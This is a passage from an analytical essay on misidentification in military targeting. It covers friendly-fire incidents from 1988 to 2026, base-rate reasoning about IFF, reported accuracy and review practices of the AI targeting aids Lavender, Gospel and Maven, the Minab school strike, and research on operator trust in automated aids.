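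Hawley starts with Patriot's design. Engineers automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without working out what the rest was or whether people could do it. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and crews' training and procedures did not include information about it. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, its units taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Training consisted of rote drills, and evaluators passed crews who could perform them. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley therefore warns against blaming the operators, who did roughly what the Army had trained them to do.

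Hawley's explanation was made after the fact and has no comparison group. Crews with the same training also made nine correct engagements, and he cannot show that better-trained crews would have held fire in the minute they had. His account of the misclassification fault is stronger than the rest because tests revealed the fault before the war. A crew that knew about it would have had a reason to doubt the symbol on the screen.

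### When an aircraft does not answer

IFF seems to offer an independent check on the software's label. Suppose that 5 percent of friendly aircraft fail to answer a query, because of a dead transponder, a wrong code or bad reception, and that enemies never answer. The 5 percent is an assumption, because the Defense Science Board published no failure rate.

With 4,500 friends for every enemy, the number of friends who do not answer is

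4,500 × 0.05 = 225 for every enemy

An aircraft that does not answer is 20 times as likely to be an enemy as one picked at random, but the probability is still only 1 in 226, or 0.4 percent. A missing reply alone would make an enemy as likely as a friend only if no more than 1 friendly aircraft in 4,500 failed to answer. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the failure rate would have to be below 1 in 45,000 for a missing reply alone to justify treating the aircraft as an enemy.

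If transponder failures are independent, requiring three unanswered queries in a row would reduce the number of silent friends from 225 per enemy to 0.6. But a transponder without power will fail all three times, so repeating the query may add almost no information.

A different cue helps more. If the software mistakes 1 friendly aircraft in 500 for a missile because of how it flies, and labels every real missile correctly, there are only 0.45 silent friendly aircraft labeled as missiles for each real one, and the probability that a silent track with that label is a missile rises to 69 percent. This assumes that silence and mislabeling are unrelated among friendly aircraft. The true probability is lower if the returning aircraft most likely to have damaged equipment also fly fast and low.

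The ratio of 4,500 to 1 is an average over a month and a whole theatre, but an operator faces the ratio on one screen at one time. With one missile and 20 friendly aircraft in view, the same 5 percent failure rate gives one silent friendly aircraft per missile, so a contact that doesn't reply is as likely to be friendly as hostile. Crews are right to treat silence as more alarming during an attack, but they can still badly misjudge how many friendly aircraft are in the air or whether the equipment is working. Both mistakes recur in later cases.

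### An airliner and two helicopters

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The failure of identification was similar to those in fratricide cases, although the victims were civilians. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and the captain fired seven minutes later.

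The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending and picking up speed, as an attacking jet would. One also reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The Navy's investigators thought he had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield and received a reply from a different aircraft on the ground. A sailor looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it, and the airliner's crew did not answer radio warnings.

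Scheduled airliners flew that corridor every day, so the base rate strongly favoured an airliner. The gun battle gave the crew reason to expect an attack, but no reason to read a rising altitude as a falling one. The investigators attributed the misreading to stress and to the crew unconsciously fitting the data to the attack they expected. The displays made the mistake easier because the large screens did not show altitude, so someone had to compare successive readings on a small one to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

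On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The helicopters were carrying coalition officers and Kurdish representatives through a no-fly zone. Army helicopters had been flying there for about three years, and hostile ones were rare.

Under the zone's rules, no friendly aircraft was supposed to enter before fighters had searched it, but the Army's helicopters routinely did. The helicopters were using an IFF code meant for flights outside the zone, so the fighters' first query failed. The lead pilot got a brief friendly reply on a second, encrypted mode and then nothing, and investigators could not determine why. The crew of a US radar aircraft had labelled the helicopters as friendly earlier in their flight but did not warn the fighters. The fighter pilots then flew past for a visual check and mistook the Black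 Hawks, which had large external fuel tanks, for Soviet-built Hinds.

The visual check was weaker confirmation than it seems, because the pilots made it at high speed, after two failed queries, and while believing that no friendly aircraft could be there. A person who expects an enemy helicopter is more likely to see one, so the check was not fully independent of the failed queries. A second classifier similarly adds little if it repeats the errors of the first.

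### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two returning US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The crew of one jet ejected before the first missile destroyed it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy released its investigation of the incident in December 2025.

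The ship belonged to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's group, which Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked that night with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. A US official told TWZ that the group shot down two of each (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*). If the group fired only at those four and the two jets, a third of its targets were friendly. The public accounts do not give the number of friendly aircraft in the air, so nobody outside the Navy can calculate the base rate or the share of friendly flights at risk.

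Marine Corps Times reports that the crew believed every friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". If no friendly aircraft are in the air, an unknown object approaching the ship has to be something else, however weak the evidence from its speed or height.

IFF should have exposed the mistake, but it had failed intermittently for weeks, and the sailors on duty did not know it was not working. Suppose, for illustration, that one missile and two friendly jets are approaching. If 5 percent of friendly jets fail to answer, an average of 0.1 friendly jets will not answer for each missile, so an object that does not answer has a 91 percent chance of being a missile. If IFF is not working, neither jet answers, and the chance falls to 33 percent, but the screen looks the same.

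Other sources of information failed during the same hours. Link 16, the data network over which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. The first sign of the error came when the carrier group's military lawyer noticed "blue tracks", which denote friendly forces, on a supposed anti-ship cruise missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

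The equipment malfunctioned and the crew made mistakes. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting defects in the Aegis system. But the investigation concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. People on watch across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to a passage Task & Purpose quotes in *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

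These findings are consistent if the information was spread among people who did not talk to each other enough. The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident, and its crew took no part in planning that day's strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the decision firmly enough. The crew also tracked a third friendly jet without firing. The accounts do not explain why, though the reason for a correct refusal under the same conditions would be useful evidence.

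### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Such accidents are not new in modern air warfare (Newdick, *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*, 2026), but losing three aircraft in one episode is unusual.

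*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites unnamed sources who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, although the term "air defences" had suggested missiles fired from the ground. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a single pilot may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. The Wall Street Journal also blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The day after the incident, TWZ wrote that the damage to one of the jets was consistent with this account, but it could not confirm it. CENTCOM declined to comment on the Kuwaiti aircraft's role, and no investigation findings appear to be public.

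If one pilot did shoot down all three jets, the errors were almost certainly not independent. Even if the chance of misidentifying each jet were 1 in 100, the chance of three independent mistakes would be one in a million. A single false belief, for instance that the jets were a hostile formation, would explain all three errors far better.

The cue that failed is unknown. A commentary in New Lines Magazine asks whether the fault was in the jets' IFF signals or in the crew or software receiving them, and links the episode to the dangers of AI. That link is speculative, because neither CENTCOM nor the reports about the Kuwaiti pilot mention an AI aid. The base rate is also unknown, because the number of friendly aircraft nearby is not public. Iranian drones were in Kuwaiti airspace, however, so a threat was far more likely than on an ordinary morning.

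The newest case has even fewer confirmed details. On 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the coast of Oman after Iranian drone and missile attacks in and around the Strait of Hormuz. Bickerton (2026) reports in *US F-16 crashes near Iran* that President Trump first said the jet might have been hit or had a mechanical problem. A semi-official Iranian news agency credited Iran's air defences, while Iran's military suggested that another American F-16 had shot the jet down. DeCamp (2026) writes in *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* that the New York Times also reported a shootdown by a second F-16 as the leading theory.

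Two days later, CENTCOM gave its first public explanation of the loss, a preliminary assessment that blamed "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The full investigation continues. Slayton (2026) notes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 before it went down. CENTCOM has not identified the second aircraft, said whether it fired a weapon or explained how the targeting went wrong, so it is not yet known whether a machine or a crew made the mistake.

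The Pentagon then replaced the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". Its spokesman Sean Parnell announced that the new term will describe attacks by friendly units on US or allied forces, as Frank reports in *Pentagon Drops Term 'Friendly Fire' After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*. The definition does not include civilians, although in ordinary English the phrase would also cover a strike on a house that analysts mistook for a command post. Researchers comparing incidents before and after December 2026 will have to search for both terms.

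The three F-15Es' share of US aircraft losses in the war is also misleading, because it does not measure how often anyone misidentified a friendly jet. The Congressional Research Service counted 81 US aircraft destroyed or damaged between 28 February and 5 October, including many drones. The three F-15Es are 4 percent of that total, but 75 percent of the four F-15 losses that Slayton describes.

### From aircraft to AI aids and civilians

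The six episodes differ too much for a common error rate, but the kinds of failure can be compared.

| Case | Friends, civilians and enemies at the time | Cue that failed | Machine or crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Daily airliners; a gun battle at sea | Altitude trend and IFF code | Crew; the tracking data were right |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Regular friendly helicopters; few hostile ones | IFF, then visual recognition | Mainly crews and procedures; part of the IFF failure is unexplained |
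| Patriot, 2003 | About 4,500 friendly flights per missile | IFF and the software's classification | Machine, and crews who accepted its label |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Two missiles and two drones shot down; friendly count not public | IFF, shared positions and the belief that all jets had landed | Both |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Iranian attack under way; friendly count not public | Not public | Reportedly a pilot; unconfirmed |
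| F-16, 2026 | After drone and missile attacks; friendly count not public | Not public | Not public |

Taken alone, the Vincennes case would support more automation, and the Patriot cases would support less. On the Vincennes, people disregarded correct data, and software that displayed "climbing" in large letters might have saved 290 lives. In the Patriot cases the software was wrong, and a more sceptical crew might have saved three lives. A rule that always favours the machine or always favours the operator would have prevented only one of these disasters. Evidence that did not share the original error, such as a correct timetable or a call to another unit that had identified the aircraft, might have helped in both. Laboratory studies of trust can test when people use such evidence, which accident reports cannot.

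None of the four cases with public findings involved a modern AI targeting aid. Patriot and Aegis followed criteria that people had written, so the British inquiry could determine that Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad. If a classifier had learned its own criteria, investigators might have found only that it gave the Tornado a high score. The lesson about rare targets applies more directly to AI aids, because it depends on how many friends and enemies there are, not on how the software works.

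Time pressure is less relevant to the strikes in the running example. Patriot's crew had about a minute and the captain of the Vincennes had a few, while the planners of those strikes have hours or days. With more time, planners have less reason to rely on a single cue, but they don't necessarily have a better one. The 1994 pilots were not under attack and flew past the helicopters to look at them, but still misidentified them.

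The record also contains mostly failures, so it can show how a human check fails but not how often it works. Investigators write long reports when a force hits its own aircraft, but rarely when an operator distrusts a label and holds fire. If crews rejected nine wrong machine recommendations for every wrong one they accepted, the accident reports would still cover only the one they accepted, and human checks would look useless.

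The biggest difference for civilians on the ground is that they carry no transponder. An airliner does, and Flight 655 was transmitting the right code when the Vincennes fired. Neither a civilian car nor an enemy vehicle will answer a military query, so a missing reply is equally likely from both and does not help tell them apart. In the air over Iraq in 2003, an object that was not friendly was very probably a threat, whereas in a city it is very probably civilian.

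Suppose 900 of the 99,900 non-targets in the running example are friendly vehicles and the rest are civilian. At the original threshold, the software produces 6,674 false alarms, about 60 of them for friendly vehicles. An IFF system that correctly identifies 95 percent of friendly vehicles would remove 57 of these false alarms and raise precision from 1.38 to 1.39 percent. If it could identify civilian vehicles as reliably, false alarms would fall to about 334 and precision would rise to 22 percent. A force can therefore greatly reduce the danger to its own troops while leaving the danger to civilians almost unchanged.

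Emblems such as the red cross and lists of protected sites partly fill the gap. They cover hospitals and schools better than people or cars. A list may also be out of date, whereas IFF equipment, when it works, sends a current signal from the object itself.

Civilians also have fewer ways to reveal a mistake. The F/A-18 crews over the Red Sea had a radio, colleagues who knew their names and a navy that had to account for a missing aircraft. People in a house that analysts have misidentified usually have none of these, and the attacking force may record the strike as a hit. An AI aid trained on such records would treat its own false alarms as confirmed targets. Any measured false-alarm rate for civilians is therefore probably too low, and only investigations on the ground can estimate by how much.

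Forces have a strong reason to avoid killing their own people, yet the Defense Science Board found that IFF had performed poorly in training for years and still had not been fixed before the 2003 war. Faults that endanger only civilians put less pressure on the force that owns the equipment, so they will probably not be fixed any faster.

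## What is known of AI targeting systems in use

Armed forces publish far less about their AI targeting aids than about friendly fire. Most public knowledge of the Israeli and US systems comes from unnamed officers, journalists' books and a few official remarks. Neither military appears to have published both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for any of these systems.

| | Lavender (Israel) | Gospel (Israel) | Maven (United States) |
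|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | People | Buildings | Objects in images and video |
| Accuracy figure | 90% | None public | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts |
| How people measured it | Hand check of several hundred people it had selected | Not public | Military tests, details not public |
| Who set the threshold | The army, which reportedly moved it | Not public | Not public |
| Time for human review | About 20 seconds | Not public | Not public |
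| Status of the information | Unnamed officers; the army disputes it | Press reports | Pentagon data that the press published in 2024 |

### Lavender and Gospel

The main account of the Lavender software is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that relies on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to a summary by Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' claims, the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names.

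According to Abraham, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved the list for general use. Because the sample included only people Lavender had selected, the 90 percent figure is the system's precision and does not measure how many militants it missed.

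At 90 percent precision, a list of 37,000 names contains about 33,300 correct names and 3,700 wrong ones. If the sample used to estimate that precision had 300 people, the number of wrong names could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,500 to 5,200 because of sampling error alone.

The length of the list supports this reading. Gaza had roughly 2.2 million people, so if Lavender had instead classified 90 percent of non-militants correctly, it would have marked nearly 220,000 of them by mistake, about six times the number of people on the list. For 90 percent of the people on a list that long to be militants, the software could have marked only about 1 non-militant in 600.

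The figure of 3,700 could be far too low, depending on what the checkers counted as correct. Not everyone affiliated with Hamas is a fighter. According to the investigation, as quoted in Longreads (2024), the software sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group, and Fortune notes that the software's training data included some civil defence workers. If the checkers counted such people as correct, the sample overstated the share who were lawful targets. The checkers may also have relied on the same intelligence files as the software, in which case they would have repeated some of its errors.

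One officer told Abraham that the number of targets kept changing with where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Lowering the threshold adds people with lower scores than those already on the list. If 95 percent of the first 20,000 names were correct and the whole list of 37,000 was 90 percent correct, only 84 percent of the last 17,000 would be correct. A sample that staff drew before the army lowered the threshold would not include any of the people added afterward.

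Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly confirming that it was a man. At that speed, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check could catch only the errors in which the software had marked a woman. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes one officer who said that he contributed nothing to the process except "a stamp of approval".

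The Israeli army denies much of this. According to The Conversation, it said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". The denial is partly about terminology, since a database that ranks people by how many suspicious characteristics they match has the same base-rate problem whether or not anyone calls it AI. But if Lavender produced no ranking, or if analysts built each case from other intelligence, the 90 percent and the 3,700 errors would mean little. Outsiders cannot settle this without records that the army has not released.

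Even less is public about Gospel, which proposes buildings to strike. Airwars reports that the system produced potential targets so fast that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory". RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the army has used AI tools more for speed than for accuracy. If the officers' accounts are right, the army's choices did more damage than the software's errors. The army could have used the same scores to produce a short list of people for analysts to investigate for weeks.

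### Maven's accuracy

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, develops software that detects objects in drone video, satellite images and radar data. "Maven" can also mean the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. This system displays those detections alongside other intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. It drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS.

The first accuracy figure for Project Maven is from December 2017, a week into combat trials in the Middle East. The software was identifying people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. A Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* says some early users in special operations found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after it began to help them, more than half of its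 detections were wrong, according to the review. Both figures could be right if the first was a hit rate, meaning the share of actual objects that the software detected, because the second is the share of its detections that were wrong.

In the best-known comparison with human analysts, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and the analysts 84 percent. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times reports these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published that year. Airwars says that snow, dense foliage and decoys cause problems, and that accuracy can also fall below 30 percent in deserts such as western Iraq. No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. Image software has improved since 2024, so the current version of Maven may be considerably more accurate.

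These figures are hard to use because the public accounts don't give the false-alarm rates. If they are hit rates, Maven would find 60 of the 100 targets in the running example in good conditions. It could make only about 7 false alarms among the 99,900 non-targets if nine in ten of its recommendations were to be right. In bad weather it would find fewer than 30 targets and could make only about 3 false alarms for the same precision. But blurred images probably cause more false alarms, so precision would fall both because Maven found fewer targets and because it made more false alarms.

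Software that is worse than analysts can still help them. Maven misses 40 percent of targets and the analysts miss 16 percent, so if their errors were independent, together they would find 93.6 percent (1 − 0.40 × 0.16). The analysts would also have to sort out the false alarms from both.

CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the US Army did much of its testing in exercises that rehearse the whole process, from finding possible targets to firing live rounds at practice targets. Testers on a firing range know where every target is, so they can accurately measure how many the system misses. But a range has few of the civilian cars and houses that cause false alarms in a war.

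The Pentagon has not published how long people spend reviewing Maven's output. The head of the agency that runs the detection software said in 2025 that it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". Airwars reports that he had also said a 20-person team using Maven outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. If those 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. The two remarks may describe different work, so this figure is only a rough indication.

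### Barisha and a strike in Iraq

In the 2019 attack near Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The detection was correct, since there was a vehicle on the road, but by the survivor's account the people in it were farm labourers on their way home. A system's accuracy figure may therefore be a poor guide to whether the people attacked are legitimate targets.

If that is true, the error came after the detection, when the commander treated the vehicle as hostile. A test that scored the software on finding vehicles would count the case as a success. Maven may still have contributed, since the vehicle might otherwise have gone unnoticed. According to Shabibi, the US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

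In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, said that Maven's software had helped to find targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car. The military accepted responsibility for a civilian death, but it may be impossible to establish whether AI played any part in that strike.

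When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said that nothing indicated its use at any point in the targeting, then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the AI-assisted strikes. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. If investigators don't record whether software proposed a target, later studies can't compare error rates with and without the software.

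### The Somalia figures

Before-and-after comparisons are the obvious substitute. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived at an airbase there in December 2017 with those in the two years after.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (at least) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

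Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and more deaths per strike account for the other 19.

That higher rate could be due to chance. If each death were an independent event, the data would be compatible with anything from a 16 percent fall in deaths per strike to a doubling. The real uncertainty is wider because one strike can kill many people. Shabibi's article mentions a strike in September 2016 that killed up to 22 members of friendly forces. If it had killed 22 civilians instead, the earlier rate would have been 0.73 deaths per strike, and the same comparison would suggest that Maven had made strikes safer.

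The rules also changed in March 2017, when President Trump exempted parts of Somalia from the near-certainty standard, which allowed commanders to strike on weaker evidence. This could raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without new software. The change came about eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes some strikes under the looser rules. Comparing those eight months with the eight months after Maven's arrival would be fairer, though the numbers would be very small.

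Troops may also not have relied on Maven as soon as it arrived. If those in Somalia disconnected it, as other early users did, some of the 153 strikes had no AI help. But deaths per strike could understate Maven's effect. If the software found more things to attack, it may have caused some of the additional strikes, which a per-strike figure would not show.

The figures support Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but not the stronger claim that it increased civilian deaths. Supporters who say AI makes strikes more precise would need to show a fall in deaths per strike, and these data contain none.

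The recent campaign in Somalia would provide a much larger sample. The US carried out 124 strikes there in 2025, against a previous annual record of 63 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year*), and at least 104 more in 2026 by the end of November. But in 2025 US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

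### The pace of strikes on Iran

The 2026 war with Iran is the largest known use of Maven. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces hit 13,000 targets within a month. An error rate of 1 percent would mean that 130 of those targets were invalid. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House said that all the targets were legitimate, while news media reported destroyed civilian facilities.

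Accounts differ on how much of this work software did. Air Force Times reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day and used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets by importance. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. This last account leaves more of the choice to people. The Pentagon has not published records that would show which account is right.

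According to O'Connor's sources, the head of CENTCOM had told Washington by July that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. For any software still searching Iran, the lower base rate is a reason to raise the threshold, but pressure to keep up the number of strikes pushes towards lowering it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

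The US target database still listed the building as part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base about ten years after a fence separated the two. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that separate entrances had appeared by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth from 2017. Just Security writes that CENTCOM officers reportedly created the strike coordinates from the old entry without checking it against current images.

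An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note did not reach the people who needed it because the military's systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. Better software might have delivered that note. Senior commanders already had other warnings, from a database, that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, but they bypassed them. Two sources said in a CNN report carried by KEYT that the commanders did so for "expediency".

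Former officials told Semafor that people had caused the mistake by supplying Maven with old data (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Other media reports, which O'Connor summarises, cite US officials who blame over-reliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Both accounts could be true if the software worked as designed and people trusted its output too much. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. Project Maven did not exist then, so such mistakes can happen without AI.

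The official inquiry has produced no public findings. Within a week, the military completed two stages of damage assessment, which indicated that the US was responsible. By early July it had not ordered the usual third stage, a full review of the intelligence. Sources told CNN that this departed from normal practice, while a US official said that a separate independent investigation had replaced it. The investigators gave CENTCOM their findings in April. Lawmakers demanded their release in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, three weeks after the vote.

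### How a wrong entry defeats an accurate classifier

Suppose a target list has 1,000 entries, each giving coordinates and the label "military building". Ten entries are out of date, and their buildings are now schools, clinics or homes. A classifier checks a picture of each site for a building at the coordinates. Even if it never makes a mistake, it will confirm all 1,000 entries, because the ten buildings are still standing.

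The classifier's answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 because a building is equally likely to appear in the picture whether the entry is right or wrong. By Bayes' rule, seeing a building therefore doesn't change the odds that the entry is right, and the list is still 99 percent right after the check.

A reviewer who sees a database entry, a matching detection and precise coordinates may count them as three independent reasons to believe that the target is military, but only the entry is evidence of that. If the software also uses the entry to calculate its score, the entry itself will make the score high.

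To find the error, analysts need evidence that differs between a base and a school, such as a new gate or a painted playground. Suppose a second program compares old and new satellite images and flags 80 percent of outdated entries and 5 percent of correct ones. It would flag 8 of the 10 outdated entries and about 50 of the 990 correct ones. Analysts would then investigate 58 sites, and if they resolved those correctly, two outdated entries would remain instead of ten.

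This checking could have been done before the war, since the school was on preselected lists of "verified targets", according to a July letter to the defense secretary from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026). At ten minutes each, checking 1,000 entries takes 167 hours, or about a week for four people. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for civilian-protection features in AI tools and so do not get them. The Pentagon had also cut staff, reducing its civilian-protection centre by about 90 percent and CENTCOM's casualty assessment team from ten people to one, according to Air Force Times, citing Politico.

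### What militaries would have to publish

Outsiders can't estimate an error rate without knowing which strikes involved an AI recommendation, and CENTCOM has said it has no way of knowing this. Airwars reports that the US agency that runs Maven's detection software already attaches a standard notice to AI-generated intelligence products. If staff copied that notice into the record of each strike that used such a product, CENTCOM could identify those strikes.

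A military would have to publish how many objects the software scored, how many it recommended as targets, how many recommendations people rejected, how long they spent on each, and how many objects its forces struck. It would also have to define a correct recommendation, since "affiliated with Hamas", "vehicle" and "lawful target" give very different results. It should report the figures separately for each period, place and version of the software, because a change in the threshold or the base rate changes the precision.

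Estimating how often targets are wrong requires checking a random sample of them, in addition to the counts. Investigating only the strikes that journalists or families complain about would bias the estimate, as would accepting the attacker's own classification of the dead. The sample need not be huge. If independent investigators examined 300 of the 13,000 targets in Iran and found three that were not military, the total number of wrong targets would probably lie between about 27 and 376. The individual cases now known to the public, such as Minab, prove that errors happen but do not show how often.

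Misses are harder to measure. In the running example, the software at its original threshold missed 7 targets among the roughly 93,000 objects it did not recommend. A random sample of 1,000 of those objects would have a 7 percent chance of including at least one missed target. Testers would have to start with targets found by other means, such as captured documents, and count how many the software had recommended.

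Militaries can reasonably object to publishing the exact threshold and the features behind the score, because an enemy could use them to test camouflage. Precision, the number of recommendations and the median review time would help an enemy much less, and a military could publish them after a delay of months. Inspectors with security clearance could check the threshold and establish who chose it.

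## How far operators trust an identification aid

An operator can trust an aid and still ignore its advice, perhaps because she has a clearer view of the target than the aid's sensor does. Researchers therefore distinguish trust, an attitude they usually measure with questionnaires, from reliance, which is behaviour such as firing when the aid labels a vehicle hostile. Reliance is calibrated when it matches how reliable the aid is where people are using it.

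*A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), calls excessive reliance on automation "misuse" and insufficient reliance "disuse". Automation bias is a kind of misuse, and disuse is also called under-reliance. Mezzacappa and colleagues (2025) note that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI aims to "ensure warfighter trust" through training, testing and confidence measures. More trust is an improvement only where people rely on an aid less than they should.

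An operator who follows an aid in proportion to its accuracy can do worse than one who always follows it, so calibrated reliance does not mean matching the two rates. Suppose an aid is right 75 percent of the time, an operator alone is right 60 percent of the time, and she cannot tell which cases the aid gets wrong. She will be right 75 percent of the time if she always follows the aid, but only 71 percent of the time if she follows it in three cases out of four and uses her own judgement in the fourth.

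An operator should overrule the aid when her own evidence in a particular case is stronger. If friends and enemies are equally common, and the aid is right about 75 percent of the time for each, the odds are 3 to 1 that its identification is correct. When the aid identifies an enemy, a blurred silhouette that favors "friend" by 2 to 1 should not outweigh it, but a clearly visible friendly marking that favors "friend" by 20 to 1 should.

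### Signals and silence

People rely on an aid both when they act on its signals and when they hold back because it gives none. The right amount of reliance can differ greatly between the two cases. At the original threshold in the running example, only 1.4 percent of the recommended objects are targets, so an operator should be very suspicious of a recommendation. Among the objects the software does not recommend, about 1 in 14,000 is a target, so she can rely almost completely on the absence of a recommendation. Asking her how much she trusts the system would not distinguish between these two kinds of reliance.

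False alarms make people less willing to act on a signal, as when the sailor in the Persian Gulf switched off a radar alarm that kept beeping. Misses make them less willing to relax when the aid gives no signal, so an operator who has found targets that the software missed will keep searching the rest of the picture herself, which leaves less time for checking recommendations.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) gave 32 students a monitoring task with an imperfect alarm. False alarms reduced the students' reliance on both the alarm and its silence, while misses appeared to reduce only their reliance on its silence. One likely reason is that people notice false alarms more easily. A reviewer who sees only recommended objects may never learn of a miss.

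In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues define two kinds of error that overtrust can cause. Operators make a commission error when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and an omission error when they fail to act because the aid did not prompt them.

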